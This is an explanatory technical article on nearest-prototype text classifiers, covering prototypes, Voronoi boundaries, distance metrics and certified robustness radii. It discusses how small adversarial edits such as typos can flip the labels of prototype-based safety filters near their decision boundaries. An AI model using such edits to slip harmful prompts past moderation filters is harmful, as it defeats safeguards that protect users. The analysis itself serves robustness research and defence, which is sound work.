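# Robustness of nearest-prototype text classifiers to small edits near decision boundaries

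## What a nearest-prototype text classifier is

A nearest-prototype text classifier compares a text with stored reference points, called prototypes, and gives it the label of the closest one. To make the comparison, an encoder, usually a neural network, turns the text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each class has one or more prototypes, which are vectors of the same length as the embedding. Engineers use the method to sort customer messages and to send queries to the right language model. Some also use it as a safety filter, which decides whether a prompt or a response is safe to pass on.

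If a text's embedding lies almost equally far from a "safe" prototype and an "unsafe" one, changing a word or even a letter can change the label. How often that happens depends on every step the classifier takes to turn the text into a label.

### From text to label

The classifier relies mainly on its encoder, which is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, whatever words they use. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the example of two customer messages, "why did you charge me twice" and "I see a duplicate payment". They share no words, but both are about billing, so a good encoder returns similar vectors for them. Each vector is a long list of numbers, 1,536 of them for the Amazon Titan encoder that *Human interaction classifier for LLM based chatbot* (2024) applies to chatbot messages.

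The next step is to measure the distance from the embedding to each prototype. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, build the classifier from two parts: a set W of prototypes w, each with a fixed class label c(w), and a distance d. With an encoder f in front, the label of a text x is

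$$c(w^*), \quad \text{where } w^* = \arg\min_{w \in W} d(f(x), w).$$

The classifier finds the prototype with the smallest distance to the input's embedding and assigns its label. Their definition compares inputs directly, and the text classifier adds an encoder. A proof about distances therefore carries over to embeddings, but not automatically to the words they represent.

Suppose a help desk has two classes, billing and delivery, with three example messages for each, and an encoder that turns each message into only two numbers. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

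| Message | Class | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| why did you charge me twice | billing | (0.9, 0.2) |
| I see a duplicate payment | billing | (0.8, 0.1) |
| my refund has not arrived | billing | (0.7, 0.3) |
| where is my parcel | delivery | (0.1, 0.9) |
| the courier never came | delivery | (0.2, 0.8) |
| my order is a week late | delivery | (0.3, 0.7) |

Averaging each group gives a billing prototype at (0.8, 0.2) and a delivery prototype at (0.2, 0.8). If a customer writes "you billed me for two orders", the encoder returns (0.7, 0.4). The Euclidean distance is 0.22 to the billing prototype and 0.64 to the delivery prototype, so the classifier labels the message as billing by a wide margin.

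Another customer writes "I paid for express delivery, please refund the fee". The message mentions both subjects, and its embedding is (0.52, 0.50). Its distance is 0.41 to the billing prototype and 0.44 to the delivery prototype, so the classifier still labels it billing, but the difference is only 0.03.

The decision boundary is the set of points at which the predicted label changes. In the example, it is the line along which the two numbers are equal, because every point there is equally far from both prototypes. Other distance measures and larger sets of prototypes give boundaries of other shapes. A tie between two prototypes of the same class does not affect the predicted label.

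### Where the prototypes come from

The help desk used class means, the simplest choice. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, define the prototype of class k as the average embedding of its labelled examples S_k:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S_k} f(x_i).$$

One reason to use the average as the prototype is that it is the point with the smallest total squared Euclidean distance to the examples. *A Framework for Deductive Semantic Content Analysis at Scale in Science Education* (2025) averages the embeddings of several example responses for each category and assigns every other response to the closest mean, using cosine similarity. *Pre-training Intent-Aware Encoders for Zero- and Few-Shot Intent Classification* (2023), which is about sorting messages by what the user wants, describes including the embedding of the class name in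 the average as one more example. When there are no examples, the embedding of the name alone is the prototype.

A mean describes its class well, but it is calculated without regard to the neighbouring classes, which learned prototypes do take into account. *LVQ_PAK The Learning Vector Quantization Program Package* (Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues, 1992) sets out the basic training rule. Training goes through the labelled examples one at a time and finds the prototype nearest to each. If the two share a class, the prototype moves a small fraction of the way toward the example; otherwise, it moves away by the same fraction. The other prototypes stay where they are. For example, suppose the fraction is 0.05 and the prototype nearest to the refund message at (0.52, 0.50) is billing at (0.8, 0.2). With the correct label, billing, the prototype moves to (0.786, 0.215), but if the message were labelled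 delivery, it would move to (0.814, 0.185).

Learned prototypes can be much more accurate than class means. In *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, Sato and Yamada sorted printed Chinese characters into 500 classes with one prototype each. Class means misclassified 0.23% of the test characters, and learned prototypes misclassified 0.05%. The test set had 6,500 characters, so the comparison is based on only about 15 errors and 3 errors, and printed characters vary less than sentences do. Still, some text classifiers also learn their prototypes. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) encodes pieces of sentences, clusters them to find prototypes, and only then trains with the labels.

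An anchor is the embedding of one chosen example text, with no averaging or training. Semantic Router, an open-source library tested in *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2025), works from such examples. A developer writes a few utterances for each route, and the library stores their vectors and compares each new query with them. The choice of examples therefore matters a lot. *LDIR* (2025), which builds readable embeddings rather than a classifier, picks anchor texts that lie far apart because similar anchors carry little separate information. *HoloAegis* (2026), a safety filter, uses "anchors" differently, to mean cluster centres, which are averages over many texts and so closer to class means.

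At the extreme, a classifier can keep every training example as a prototype. This is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, treat as a special case of the same design. The chatbot classifier mentioned above is similar but uses the three nearest examples instead of one. Keeping every example means storing and searching them all, and it isn't obviously more accurate. Voráček and Hein got better accuracy on images with a smaller set of learned prototypes.

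*A Neural Few-Shot Text Classification Reality Check* (2021) mainly compares prototypical networks, which use class means, with matching networks, which weigh the individual examples. With five classes, five examples of each and Euclidean distance, prototypical networks reached 79.2% accuracy on a set of questions, compared with 69.6% for matching networks. On an easier set of user requests, the gap was only 98.4% to 97.7%. Averaging seems to help when examples are few and noisy.

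The four sources overlap. When each class has only one example, the class mean, the anchor and the training example are the same. Some classifiers also use prototypes without always assigning the label of the nearest one. In the text models in *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023), a final trained layer computes the label from the distances to all the prototypes, so the closest prototype strongly influences the label but doesn't determine it alone. Evidence about these models therefore applies only indirectly to the strict nearest-prototype rule.

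### A short history

Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, trace the method to the late 1980s, when Teuvo Kohonen introduced the first version of learning vector quantization, the pull-and-push rule described above. A later variant, LVQ2.1, moved two prototypes at each step, the nearest of the right class and the nearest of a wrong class. Sato and Yamada showed that this rule moves the more distant prototype farther. Because that is usually the wrong-class prototype, the pushing outweighs the pulling over time and the prototypes drift apart. Their generalized version, GLVQ, made the pull stronger than the push and had the prototypes learn mainly from examples near the boundary. In 2017 Snell and colleagues combined class means with a trained neural encoder for tasks with only a handful of examples per class. They tested this on images of handwritten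 characters and photographs of objects and birds. Text models followed, including classifiers for sentiment and propaganda. *MD-ProTector* (2026), which detects machine-written text with several prototypes per class, includes in the same line of work ProtoryNet, a model that classifies a document by the sequence of prototypes its sentences resemble.

### Why people choose the design

People usually use a nearest-prototype classifier because they have few labelled examples. *The Devil is in the Details* (2022) tested prototypical networks on four collections of user requests. They averaged 82.73 out of 100 with one labelled example per class and 91.44 with five, while random guessing scored about 20. A baseline with a fixed encoder averaged 29.74 and 43.38, respectively. The prototypes need few labels because the encoder has already learned from many other labelled examples.

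Updating the classifier also takes little work. To add a class, one embeds some examples and averages them, without retraining. If the help desk adds the refund message to its three billing examples, the billing mean moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.73, 0.275). The boundary moves too, so other texts close to it can change label without being edited. *Smart Model Routing* adds that when a system searches a bank of examples, somebody has to keep the bank representative and up to date, and the search adds delay. The same efficiency attracts people who build safety filters. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,000 training samples were enough for its prototype filter to match dedicated moderation models.

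A nearest-prototype classifier can also justify a label by showing which prototype the text most resembled. Saralajew and colleagues note that this makes such classifiers a preferred choice in medicine, where clinical trials require interpretable models. Nova and Estévez contrast prototypes, which are typical cases, with the extreme cases that define the boundary of a support vector machine, another standard kind of classifier.

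A prototype's value as an explanation depends on where it came from. An anchor is a real text that anyone can read, whereas a class mean such as (0.8, 0.2) does not correspond to any customer's message. *ProtoSemImage* (2026) similarly argues that people cannot view a vector prototype as a whole, and proposes using images as prototypes instead. Sourati and colleagues take a more modest approach. They train each prototype to stay near at least one training text, then use the closest texts to explain the classification. Even a readable prototype explains only the last step, because it shows which stored text was nearest but not why the encoder placed the input near it.

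### When a changed label is a mistake

An adversarial edit is a small change to a text, chosen to change its predicted label but not its meaning. In one example from Sourati and colleagues, "breeze" becomes "wind" and "leaves" becomes "lEaves". In another, stray spaces and digits break up the words "embarrassingly foolish", which a person can still read easily.

A label change near a boundary can be correct if the edit changes the request. The help desk classifier correctly labels "I paid for express delivery, please refund the fee" as billing, but only by a narrow margin. If the customer types "payed" and "xpress", the embedding shifts to (0.48, 0.51), which is 0.45 from billing and 0.40 from delivery. The label wrongly becomes delivery, even though the customer still wants a refund. If the customer instead writes "I paid for express delivery, please find the parcel", the embedding shifts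 to (0.30, 0.65). The label again becomes delivery, which is correct because the request has changed.

Both times, the rule found a new nearest prototype. Whether the change was justified depends on what the two texts mean, which a reader has to judge. Voráček and Hein make this point about images. Images with the same content should get the same label, except at the true boundary between the classes, but a person would have to judge every pair to check this. Researchers therefore use a small distance in place of human judgment, assuming that images within it look the same to people. That assumption is much less safe for text, where changing one letter can reverse the meaning, as in "the bridge is now open" and "the bridge is not open".

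The exception at the true boundary matters for text too, because some messages belong to two classes, such as one from a customer who wants both the parcel and the refund. If two careful people would label a text differently, a classifier that changes its label after a trivial edit is unstable, but neither label is clearly wrong.

The attack success rate, a measure of robustness, is the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label an attack changes. It measures error only if the edits preserve the meaning of the text. Sourati and colleagues intended their edits to do so but did not check each one. One of their examples changes "rescue Engineer Company" to "Res©ue operation Company". The odd symbol is harmless, but replacing "Engineer" with "operation" changes the meaning. For one part of their tests, they used a public collection of edited sentences that human evaluators had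 already filtered, which is a better but more expensive safeguard.

A safety filter should change its label when an edit makes a request harmful, but not when an edit only adds a typo. For example, it should allow a question about which cleaning products give off dangerous fumes. If the user adds "so that I can hurt my neighbour", the label should change to unsafe, and it should stay unsafe if "neighbour" is misspelled. Robustness to small edits is therefore not enough by itself, since a filter whose label never changed under such edits would ignore the added phrase as well as the misspelling.

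## How prototypes divide the embedding space

Under Euclidean distance, the boundary between two prototypes is always straight, as in the help desk example, and we can find its position with a little algebra.

### The boundary between two prototypes

Let a and b be the prototypes and z an embedding equally far from both. If the distances are equal, so are their squares:

$$\|z-a\|^2 = \|z-b\|^2.$$

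Multiplying out gives z·z − 2a·z + a·a on the left and z·z − 2b·z + b·b on the right. The term z·z cancels, which removes the only squared term in z and leaves a linear equation:

$$(b-a)\cdot z = \frac{\|b\|^2-\|a\|^2}{2}.$$

Its solutions form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The hyperplane crosses the segment from a to b at its midpoint, at a right angle. Voráček and Hein give the same equation for their image classifiers, but it holds for any vectors, including text embeddings.

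At the help desk, a is (0.8, 0.2) and b is (0.2, 0.8). They have the same length, so the right-hand side is zero and the boundary is the diagonal z₁ = z₂. Adding the refund message to the billing examples moved a to (0.73, 0.275) and changed the equation to −0.53z₁ + 0.525z₂ = 0.036. For the misspelled refund message at (0.48, 0.51), which the classifier had wrongly labelled delivery, the left-hand side is 0.013. This is below 0.036, so the message is now labelled billing. The extra example corrected the error without changing the encoder, but any delivery question in the strip that moved to the billing side would now be mislabelled.

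Snell and colleagues use the same cancellation to show that a classifier with one mean per class is an ordinary linear classifier. Dropping z·z from the squared distance to the class mean c_k and reversing the sign leaves the score

$$2c_k\cdot z - \|c_k\|^2,$$

and the class with the highest score wins. Any linear classifier has this form, a set of weights and a constant for each class. Here both come from averaging, whereas most linear classifiers fit them by reducing errors. With two classes, a single hyperplane separates everything.

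A flat boundary in the embedding space can correspond to a very complicated boundary among texts. Snell and colleagues suggest that a flat boundary limits the classifier little, because the encoder can learn all the non-linearity the task needs. Their evidence comes from image encoders that they trained for nearest-prototype classification. A developer who computes class means from a ready-made text encoder's embeddings has less reason to expect the same result, since nobody trained that encoder to separate those particular classes with a flat boundary.

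Textbooks on text classification call this method Rocchio classification. Stanford NLP's online textbook explains that the method needs classes that are roughly spherical and similar in size. In the textbook's example, documents about the United Kingdom are more scattered than documents about Kenya. One document just on the Kenya side of the boundary is labeled Kenya, although it fits the United Kingdom class better. The problem is worse when one class is narrow and the other contains everything else, such as documents about China against all other documents. Treating the two classes as equally wide produces many false positives.

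### Several prototypes per class

The same textbook describes classes that form two separate clusters. Burma changed its name to Myanmar in 1989, and documents from before and after the change may not have similar vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older documents cluster at (0.1, 0.5) and the newer ones at (0.9, 0.5), while documents about another country cluster at (0.5, 0.6). The mean of the Burma class is (0.5, 0.5), where it has no documents. A newer document at (0.85, 0.58) is 0.359 from that mean and 0.351 from the other country's mean, so the classifier assigns it to the other country. If each cluster has its own prototype, the document is 0.09 from the prototype for newer Burma documents and is classified correctly.

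Each prototype has a Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other prototype. Every wall of a cell lies on the bisector between two prototypes, so the cells are convex and flat-sided. All points in a cell get the same label (*Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, 2015), so a class occupies the union of its prototypes' cells, which can have dents or consist of separate pieces. Learning vector quantization produces such regions by design, because it compresses the examples into a few representatives (*Random Voronoi Networks*, 2026).

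With enough prototypes, the flat pieces of a decision boundary can approximate a curve. *Bounds for the VC Dimension of 1NN Prototype Sets* (2019) proves that N + 1 prototypes can reproduce any convex region with N flat sides. The construction places one prototype inside the region and reflects it across each side to get the others, which have the opposite label. Each side then lies on the perpendicular bisector between the inner prototype and one outer prototype. For a square whose sides run from 0.4 to 0.6 in both directions, the inner prototype can sit at (0.5, 0.5) and the outer ones at (0.3, 0.5), (0.7, 0.5), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7).

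A prototype's cell is the region of embedding space closer to it than to any other prototype. In two dimensions, five prototypes are enough to close one cell on all sides. In the 1,536 dimensions of the Titan encoder, a closed cell needs at least 1,537 flat sides. A classifier with a handful of prototypes has far too few to close a cell, so its cells extend far beyond the examples, and it still labels a text unlike any of them.

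### Cosine similarity and the length of a class mean

For vectors of length one, half the squared Euclidean distance equals one minus the cosine similarity, an identity that *Continual Prototype Evolution* (2020) uses to replace one measure with the other. If the embeddings and the prototypes all have length one, each text gets the same label under either measure. Text encoders usually produce embeddings of length one, as Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) found for 28 of the 29 models they checked in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*.

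Class means differ in length because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so a more scattered class has a shorter mean. The textbook chapter *Vector Space Classification* notes that cosine similarity and Euclidean distance therefore generally behave differently when one of the vectors is a mean, although the difference shrinks as the text and the mean get closer.

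The difference can change a label. Take a text whose embedding z has length one. Class A's mean has length 0.95 and a cosine of 0.6 to the text, and class B's mean has length 0.50 and a cosine of 0.5. By cosine similarity, the text belongs to A. The squared Euclidean distance to a mean c is

$$\|z-c\|^2 = 1 + \|c\|^2 - 2\|c\|\cos(z,c).$$

The squared Euclidean distance from the text to prototype A is 1 + 0.9025 − 1.14 = 0.7625, and the squared distance to prototype B is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. The classifier therefore assigns the text to B.

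The Euclidean answer is reasonable here. When a class consists of unit-length embeddings, the length of its mean equals the average cosine between its members and that mean. Members of A therefore have an average cosine of 0.95 to their mean, so a text at 0.6 is an outlier, whereas 0.5 is typical for B. Euclidean distance accounts for this scatter through the length of the mean. If the developer first rescales both means to length one, the squared distances become 0.8 and 1.0, and the label is A again. Two systems with the same encoder and examples can therefore assign different labels if only one includes the line of code that rescales the means.

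Both boundaries are hyperplanes. The Euclidean one passes through the midpoint between the prototypes, while the cosine one always passes through the origin.

In image tests, Snell and colleagues found Euclidean distance substantially more accurate than cosine similarity. They conjecture that this is because the mean is the point closest to its examples under squared Euclidean distance, a property they tie to a family of distances that excludes cosine. The gap was much smaller in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, where Kadadekar (2026) used four text encoders, without retraining them, to score chatbot responses against one safe and one unsafe class mean. Kadadekar measured the chance that a random safe response ranks above a random unsafe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On two collections with human labels, cosine was level or ahead by at most 0.009. On a third, labelled by a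 jury of language models, Euclidean distance was ahead by 0.005 to 0.033. These figures describe rankings over whole collections, so individual texts near the boundary may still change label with the metric.

### Distances that allow for spread

Mahalanobis distance takes the spread of a class into account directly. It uses a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how those variations go together. The squared distance to a mean μ is

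$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

A step of a given length adds less to the distance in directions where embeddings vary more. If all classes share one Σ, the squared terms in z cancel as before, and the boundary is still a hyperplane through the midpoint between the means, but it is generally no longer perpendicular to the segment joining them.

Suppose help desk messages have a variance of 0.04 in the first number and 0.01 in the second. A message at (0.60, 0.55) lies on the billing side of the diagonal, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 13.25 to billing and 10.25 to delivery, so its label changes to delivery. This happens because the message differs from billing mostly in the second number, where the smaller variance gives differences more weight.

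Changing the metric in this way made a large difference in the safety filter by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, which compares a language model's internal vectors for a prompt with safe and harmful prototypes. With only the model's last layer, replacing Euclidean with Mahalanobis distance raised the average F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms, by 5.8 to 10.4 points on four models. The filter uses a shared covariance, so the boundary within a layer stays flat and the gain probably came from tilting it.

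If each class has its own covariance, the squared terms no longer cancel and the boundary becomes quadratic. In two dimensions, it is an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola. This gives scattered classes the extra room that the United Kingdom documents needed. *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification* (2019), which concerns images, argues for separate covariances on the grounds that plain Euclidean distance implicitly assumes every class has the same round spread.

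Such flexibility takes a lot of data, because a covariance matrix for 1,536 dimensions has about 1.18 million distinct entries, and five examples of a class are too few to determine them. Sharing one matrix across classes helps, as does a regularized estimate like the one Chrabąszcz and colleagues use. One version of learning vector quantization learns a similar matrix during training. *Optimum Reject Options* describes a form with a single matrix for the whole space, which keeps the boundaries between cells flat, and another with a separate matrix for each prototype, which can curve them.

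### Thresholds and trained layers

Some classifiers have only one prototype and a threshold. They accept a text only if its cosine similarity to the prototype is at least, for example, 0.8. Unit-length embeddings lie on a sphere, and the accepted ones form a cap that extends about 37 degrees from the prototype at this threshold. Several prototypes give several caps, usually with uncovered space between them. Unlike a Voronoi cell, a cap can leave an unfamiliar text unlabelled, but whether it does depends on the threshold. For a safety filter, it also matters which class the prototype represents. Kadadekar found that similarity to a safe prototype alone separates safe from unsafe responses poorly.

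A classifier that applies a trained layer to the distances, as in the text models of Sourati and colleagues, can give a text a different label from that of its nearest prototype. Suppose the learned rule labels a text safe if its distance to the safe prototype is less than 0.8 times its distance to the unsafe one. A text at distances 0.40 and 0.45 is then labeled unsafe, because 0.8 × 0.45 is 0.36, even though the safe prototype is closer. Under Euclidean distance, the boundary of this rule is a sphere enclosing the safe prototype instead of the bisector between the two prototypes.

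The complete filter of Chrabąszcz and colleagues also has a trained step. It calculates a probability of harm at each layer of the language model and sums the probabilities using learned weights. With Mahalanobis distance, this raised F1 by 0.6 to 3.4 points over using the last layer alone. However, a prompt may be closer to the safe prototype in some layers and still be classified as harmful, so no single set of bisectors describes the boundary.

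### When embeddings crowd together

Many encoders produce embeddings that cluster around a common direction or vary mostly along a few directions. Researchers call both patterns anisotropy. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured both in nineteen encoders, six of which are shown in the table.

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random text pairs | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
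|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.3% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

GPT-2, RoBERTa and Qwen are language models not tuned for comparing texts, and the other three are encoders built for that purpose. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports similar crowding in four untuned Turkish encoders, with average cosines of 0.78 to 0.98 between random sentences. E5-large's embeddings share a strong common direction, but their variance is well spread, so the two patterns do not always occur together.

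Ren and colleagues measured the common direction by averaging the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. The average had length 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6, 0.59 for BGE-base and 0.85 for an instruction-tuned version of E5-large. For unit-length embeddings, the mean cosine of random pairs is the square of this length. For BGE-base that is 0.35, close to the 0.316 that Parupudi measured on other sentences.

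If every embedding contains the same vector m, m does not affect a classifier that uses Euclidean distance, because every class mean also contains m and it cancels in the difference z − c. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found that subtracting the common mean without rescaling changed average benchmark scores by no more than 0.15 percentage points. Cosine similarity does change, because m makes all the embeddings point in more similar directions. A cosine threshold of 0.8 that works for all-MiniLM-L6 would accept almost any text with GPT-2.

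Class means are even more alike than individual texts, because averaging cancels what is particular to each text and keeps what they share. Kadadekar measured cosines of 0.825 to 0.999 between safe and unsafe means across twelve combinations of encoder and collection. The cosines were 0.837 to 0.967 even for all-MiniLM-L6, whose embeddings hardly crowd together. Those values are probably high because the safe and unsafe responses answered similar prompts and so shared topics, since the encoder's common direction cannot explain them.

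Two prototypes of length 0.9 with a cosine of 0.999 are only 0.04 apart. The direction between them can still help distinguish the classes. In Kadadekar's tests, it ranked safe responses above unsafe ones 59% to 79% of the time. But the boundary is perpendicular to the short line between the prototypes, so a small error in either prototype can tilt the boundary a long way. Averaging only a few examples to estimate each prototype is therefore riskier when the classes share most of their content.

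Unlike a common component, variance concentrated in a few dimensions also affects Euclidean distance, because those dimensions contribute most of every distance. Parupudi removed the ten strongest directions from each encoder's embeddings and checked how well cosine similarity matched the datasets' similarity labels. The average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417 for the nine crowded encoders but fell by 0.014 for the ten well-spread ones, because their strongest directions carried useful information.

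Ren and colleagues likewise found that mild corrections work best. Removing only the common direction raised the average score by 0.62 points for E5 and lowered it by 0.05 for all-MiniLM-L6. Full whitening, which rescales every direction to equal variance, lowered the average scores of all five models they tested by 0.64 to 5.18 points.

Whitening is closely related to Mahalanobis distance, which helped Chrabąszcz and colleagues so much. But Ren and colleagues whitened embeddings from encoders already tuned for comparing texts, using variances from unlabelled Wikipedia sentences, whereas Chrabąszcz and colleagues used the internal vectors of language models, which tend to be more crowded, and estimated the covariance from prompts labelled for the task. Rescaling may therefore help mainly when the space is crowded and the covariance comes from the texts the classifier has to separate.

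## How far an embedding lies from the boundary

For a given set of prototypes and distance measure, each embedding must move some minimum distance before its label can change. A certified radius is a distance proven to be no greater than that minimum. The simplest proof uses only two numbers, both of which the classifier already calculates. The proof covers movements of the embedding, but how far a text edit moves the embedding depends on the encoder.

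### The hypothesis margin

Let z be an embedding that the classifier labels correctly. The nearest prototype of the correct class is at distance a from z, and the nearest prototype of any other class is at a larger distance b. Suppose an edit moves z a distance r to z′.

The triangle inequality states that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. The distance from z′ to the right-class prototype is therefore at most a + r, and the distance from z′ to any wrong-class prototype is at least b − r. The label cannot change as long as a + r is less than b − r, which is the same as

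$$r < \frac{b-a}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is the hypothesis margin. For the help desk's borderline refund message at (0.52, 0.50), a is 0.410 and b is 0.439, so the margin is 0.014. Typing "payed" and "xpress" moved the embedding by 0.041, almost three times the margin, and the label changed. The clear billing message at (0.7, 0.4) has a margin of 0.208, so a movement of 0.041 in any direction would not change its label.

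The margin originally measured how far the prototypes, rather than the inputs, could move without changing the labels of the given examples. Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues (2002) used it in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm* to prove generalization bounds, which limit how badly a classifier can do on new data. *Dynamics and Generalization Ability of LVQ Algorithms* credits them with first pointing out that such bounds do not depend on the number of dimensions.

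In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues used the margin to derive a robustness certificate. They first proved that the prototypes can move by exactly half the difference between the two distances before the label can change. Shifting an input by some vector has the same effect on its distances as shifting every prototype by the opposite vector, so they concluded that no shift of the input smaller than half the difference can change its label.

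Their proof covers distances that come from a seminorm, a measure of vector length. Voráček and Hein showed in 2022, with the short proof above, that the triangle inequality is enough. They call distances that satisfy it semi-metrics, a term some other authors use for distances without the triangle inequality.

With this extension, the inputs need not be vectors. For instance, a classifier could compare texts by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. A text 3 edits from its own class's prototype and 9 from the nearest prototype of another class would keep its label under any two edits. This guarantee would apply to the text itself, but without an encoder the classifier could not recognize paraphrases.

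Cosine distance, defined as one minus the cosine, does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance between neighbouring vectors is 0.29, but the distance between the first and last is 1. The margin formula relies on the triangle inequality, so it can fail with cosine distances, but it works with angles.

### The exact distance for two prototypes

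With Euclidean distance and one prototype per class, the boundary is a hyperplane, and the exact distance to it is hardly more work than the margin. Let D be the distance between the two prototypes. The quantity b² − a² is zero on the boundary, and because the squared terms in z cancel, it changes at a constant rate as the embedding moves in a straight line. The fastest way to reduce it is to move parallel to the line from the right prototype to the wrong one, which lowers it by 2D for each unit of distance. The embedding therefore reaches the boundary after

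$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2D} = \frac{b-a}{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{D}.$$

In the second form, the last factor is at least 1 because the path from one prototype to the other through z has length a + b, which cannot be shorter than the direct distance D. The exact distance is therefore never less than the hypothesis margin.

Suppose the correct prototype is at (0, 0), the wrong one at (4, 0) and the embedding at (1.5, 2). The embedding is then a = 2.5 from the correct prototype and b = 3.202 from the wrong one, and the prototypes are D = 4 apart. The hypothesis margin is (3.202 − 2.5)/2 = 0.351, and the exact distance to the boundary is (10.25 − 6.25)/8 = 0.5. This matches the geometry, since the boundary is the vertical line through (2, 0), half a unit to the right of the embedding.

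The two quantities are easy to confuse. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) describes the certified radius as half the distance to the decision boundary, although the formula beside it is the correct half-difference of two distances. In the example, half the distance to the boundary would be 0.25, which is neither the margin nor the exact distance. A worse mistake is to apply the margin formula to squared distances, which many programs calculate to avoid taking a square root. Half the difference would then be 2, four times the safe distance.

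The margin equals the exact distance when the embedding lies on the segment between the prototypes, since a + b is then D. The borderline refund message lies almost exactly on that segment, so its margin and exact distance are both 0.014. Off the segment, the margin is smaller than the exact distance. In one example from Voráček and Hein, the embedding is at 0 on a line, the right prototype at 1 and the wrong one at 2. The boundary is 1.5 away, but the margin is only 0.5 (the paper misprints it as 1).

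The gap can be much larger for text embeddings. For example, two class means of length 0.9 might be 0.04 apart, like the pair with a cosine of 0.999 described earlier. If the text embeddings have length one, they lie about 0.44 from their class mean, so a + b is about 0.87 and the exact distance is roughly twenty times the hypothesis margin. A text 0.02 from the boundary would have a margin of about 0.001, which on its own would make the text seem far more fragile than it is. For a filter with one safe and one unsafe mean, there is little reason to use the margin instead of the exact formula.

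### Several prototypes per class

The distance formula is exact only when each class has one prototype. To change label, an embedding must move closer to some wrong-class prototype than to every prototype of its own class, and moving away from one prototype of its own class may bring it closer to another.

Suppose the right class in the example gets a second prototype at (4, 3). The embedding at (1.5, 2) is still nearest to (0, 0), so its hypothesis margin is still 0.351. Moving it half a unit to the right takes it to (2, 2), which is equally far from (0, 0) and the wrong prototype at (4, 0). But (2, 2) is closer to (4, 3) than to either, so the label is still right. The wrong prototype's cell is now the region to the right of x = 2 and below y = 1.5. Its nearest point to the embedding is the corner at (2, 1.5), which is 0.707 away.

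With more prototypes and dimensions, finding the nearest point of such a cell requires a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem with a squared distance to minimize and linear conditions to satisfy. For a wrong-class prototype v and right-class prototypes w_i, the program is

$$\min_x \|x-z\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x-v\| \le \|x-w_i\| \text{ for every } i.$$

Each condition keeps x on one side of a hyperplane, so it is linear. There is one program for each wrong-class prototype, and the smallest solution gives the exact distance to the boundary. Voráček and Hein avoid solving most of the programs:

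1. Find the right-class prototype nearest to the embedding and calculate the two-prototype distance for it and each wrong-class prototype. The smallest result is a lower bound on the exact distance.
2. Take the boundary point that gave this result. If no right-class prototype is closer to it than the wrong-class one, the bound is exact and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, solve the quadratic program for that wrong-class prototype and keep the solution as the best candidate so far.
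4. Go through the remaining wrong-class prototypes. Skip any whose two-prototype distance is no smaller than the best candidate, because its program cannot give a smaller answer, and solve the others.

In the example, the first step gives 0.5, the second fails because (4, 3) is closer to (2, 2), and the third gives 0.707. The search ends there because there is only one wrong prototype.

The shortcuts greatly reduce the computation. Voráček and Hein tested the method on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with 400 prototypes for each of the ten digits. The second step settled about a third of the correctly classified images. The others needed an average of 1.77 quadratic programs each, out of a possible 3,600, and the whole calculation took about half a second per image. The second step settled 73% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using a classifier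 with 128 prototypes per class.

This efficiency depends on Euclidean distance. Voráček and Hein also worked out the computational complexity when the classifier, the attacker or both use a different distance. The ℓ1 distance adds up the changes in all coordinates, ℓ2 is Euclidean distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change in any one coordinate. In the table, the first entry in each cell is the complexity for one pair of prototypes, and the second is for several right-class prototypes. The number of dimensions is d.

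| Classifier's distance | Attack measured in ℓ1 | Attack measured in ℓ2 | Attack measured in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard; NP-hard | NP-hard; NP-hard | d log d; polynomial |
| ℓ2 | d; polynomial | d; polynomial | d; polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | d; NP-hard | d log d; NP-hard | d; NP-hard |

If a problem is NP-hard, no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Voráček and Hein prove that finding the distance to the boundary is NP-hard under ℓ∞ when the right class has several prototypes, by showing that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a logic problem known to be hard. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the boundary between two prototypes can bend, so the points closer to the wrong one no longer form a flat-sided region. Most text classifiers avoid the hard cases because they use Euclidean or cosine distance.

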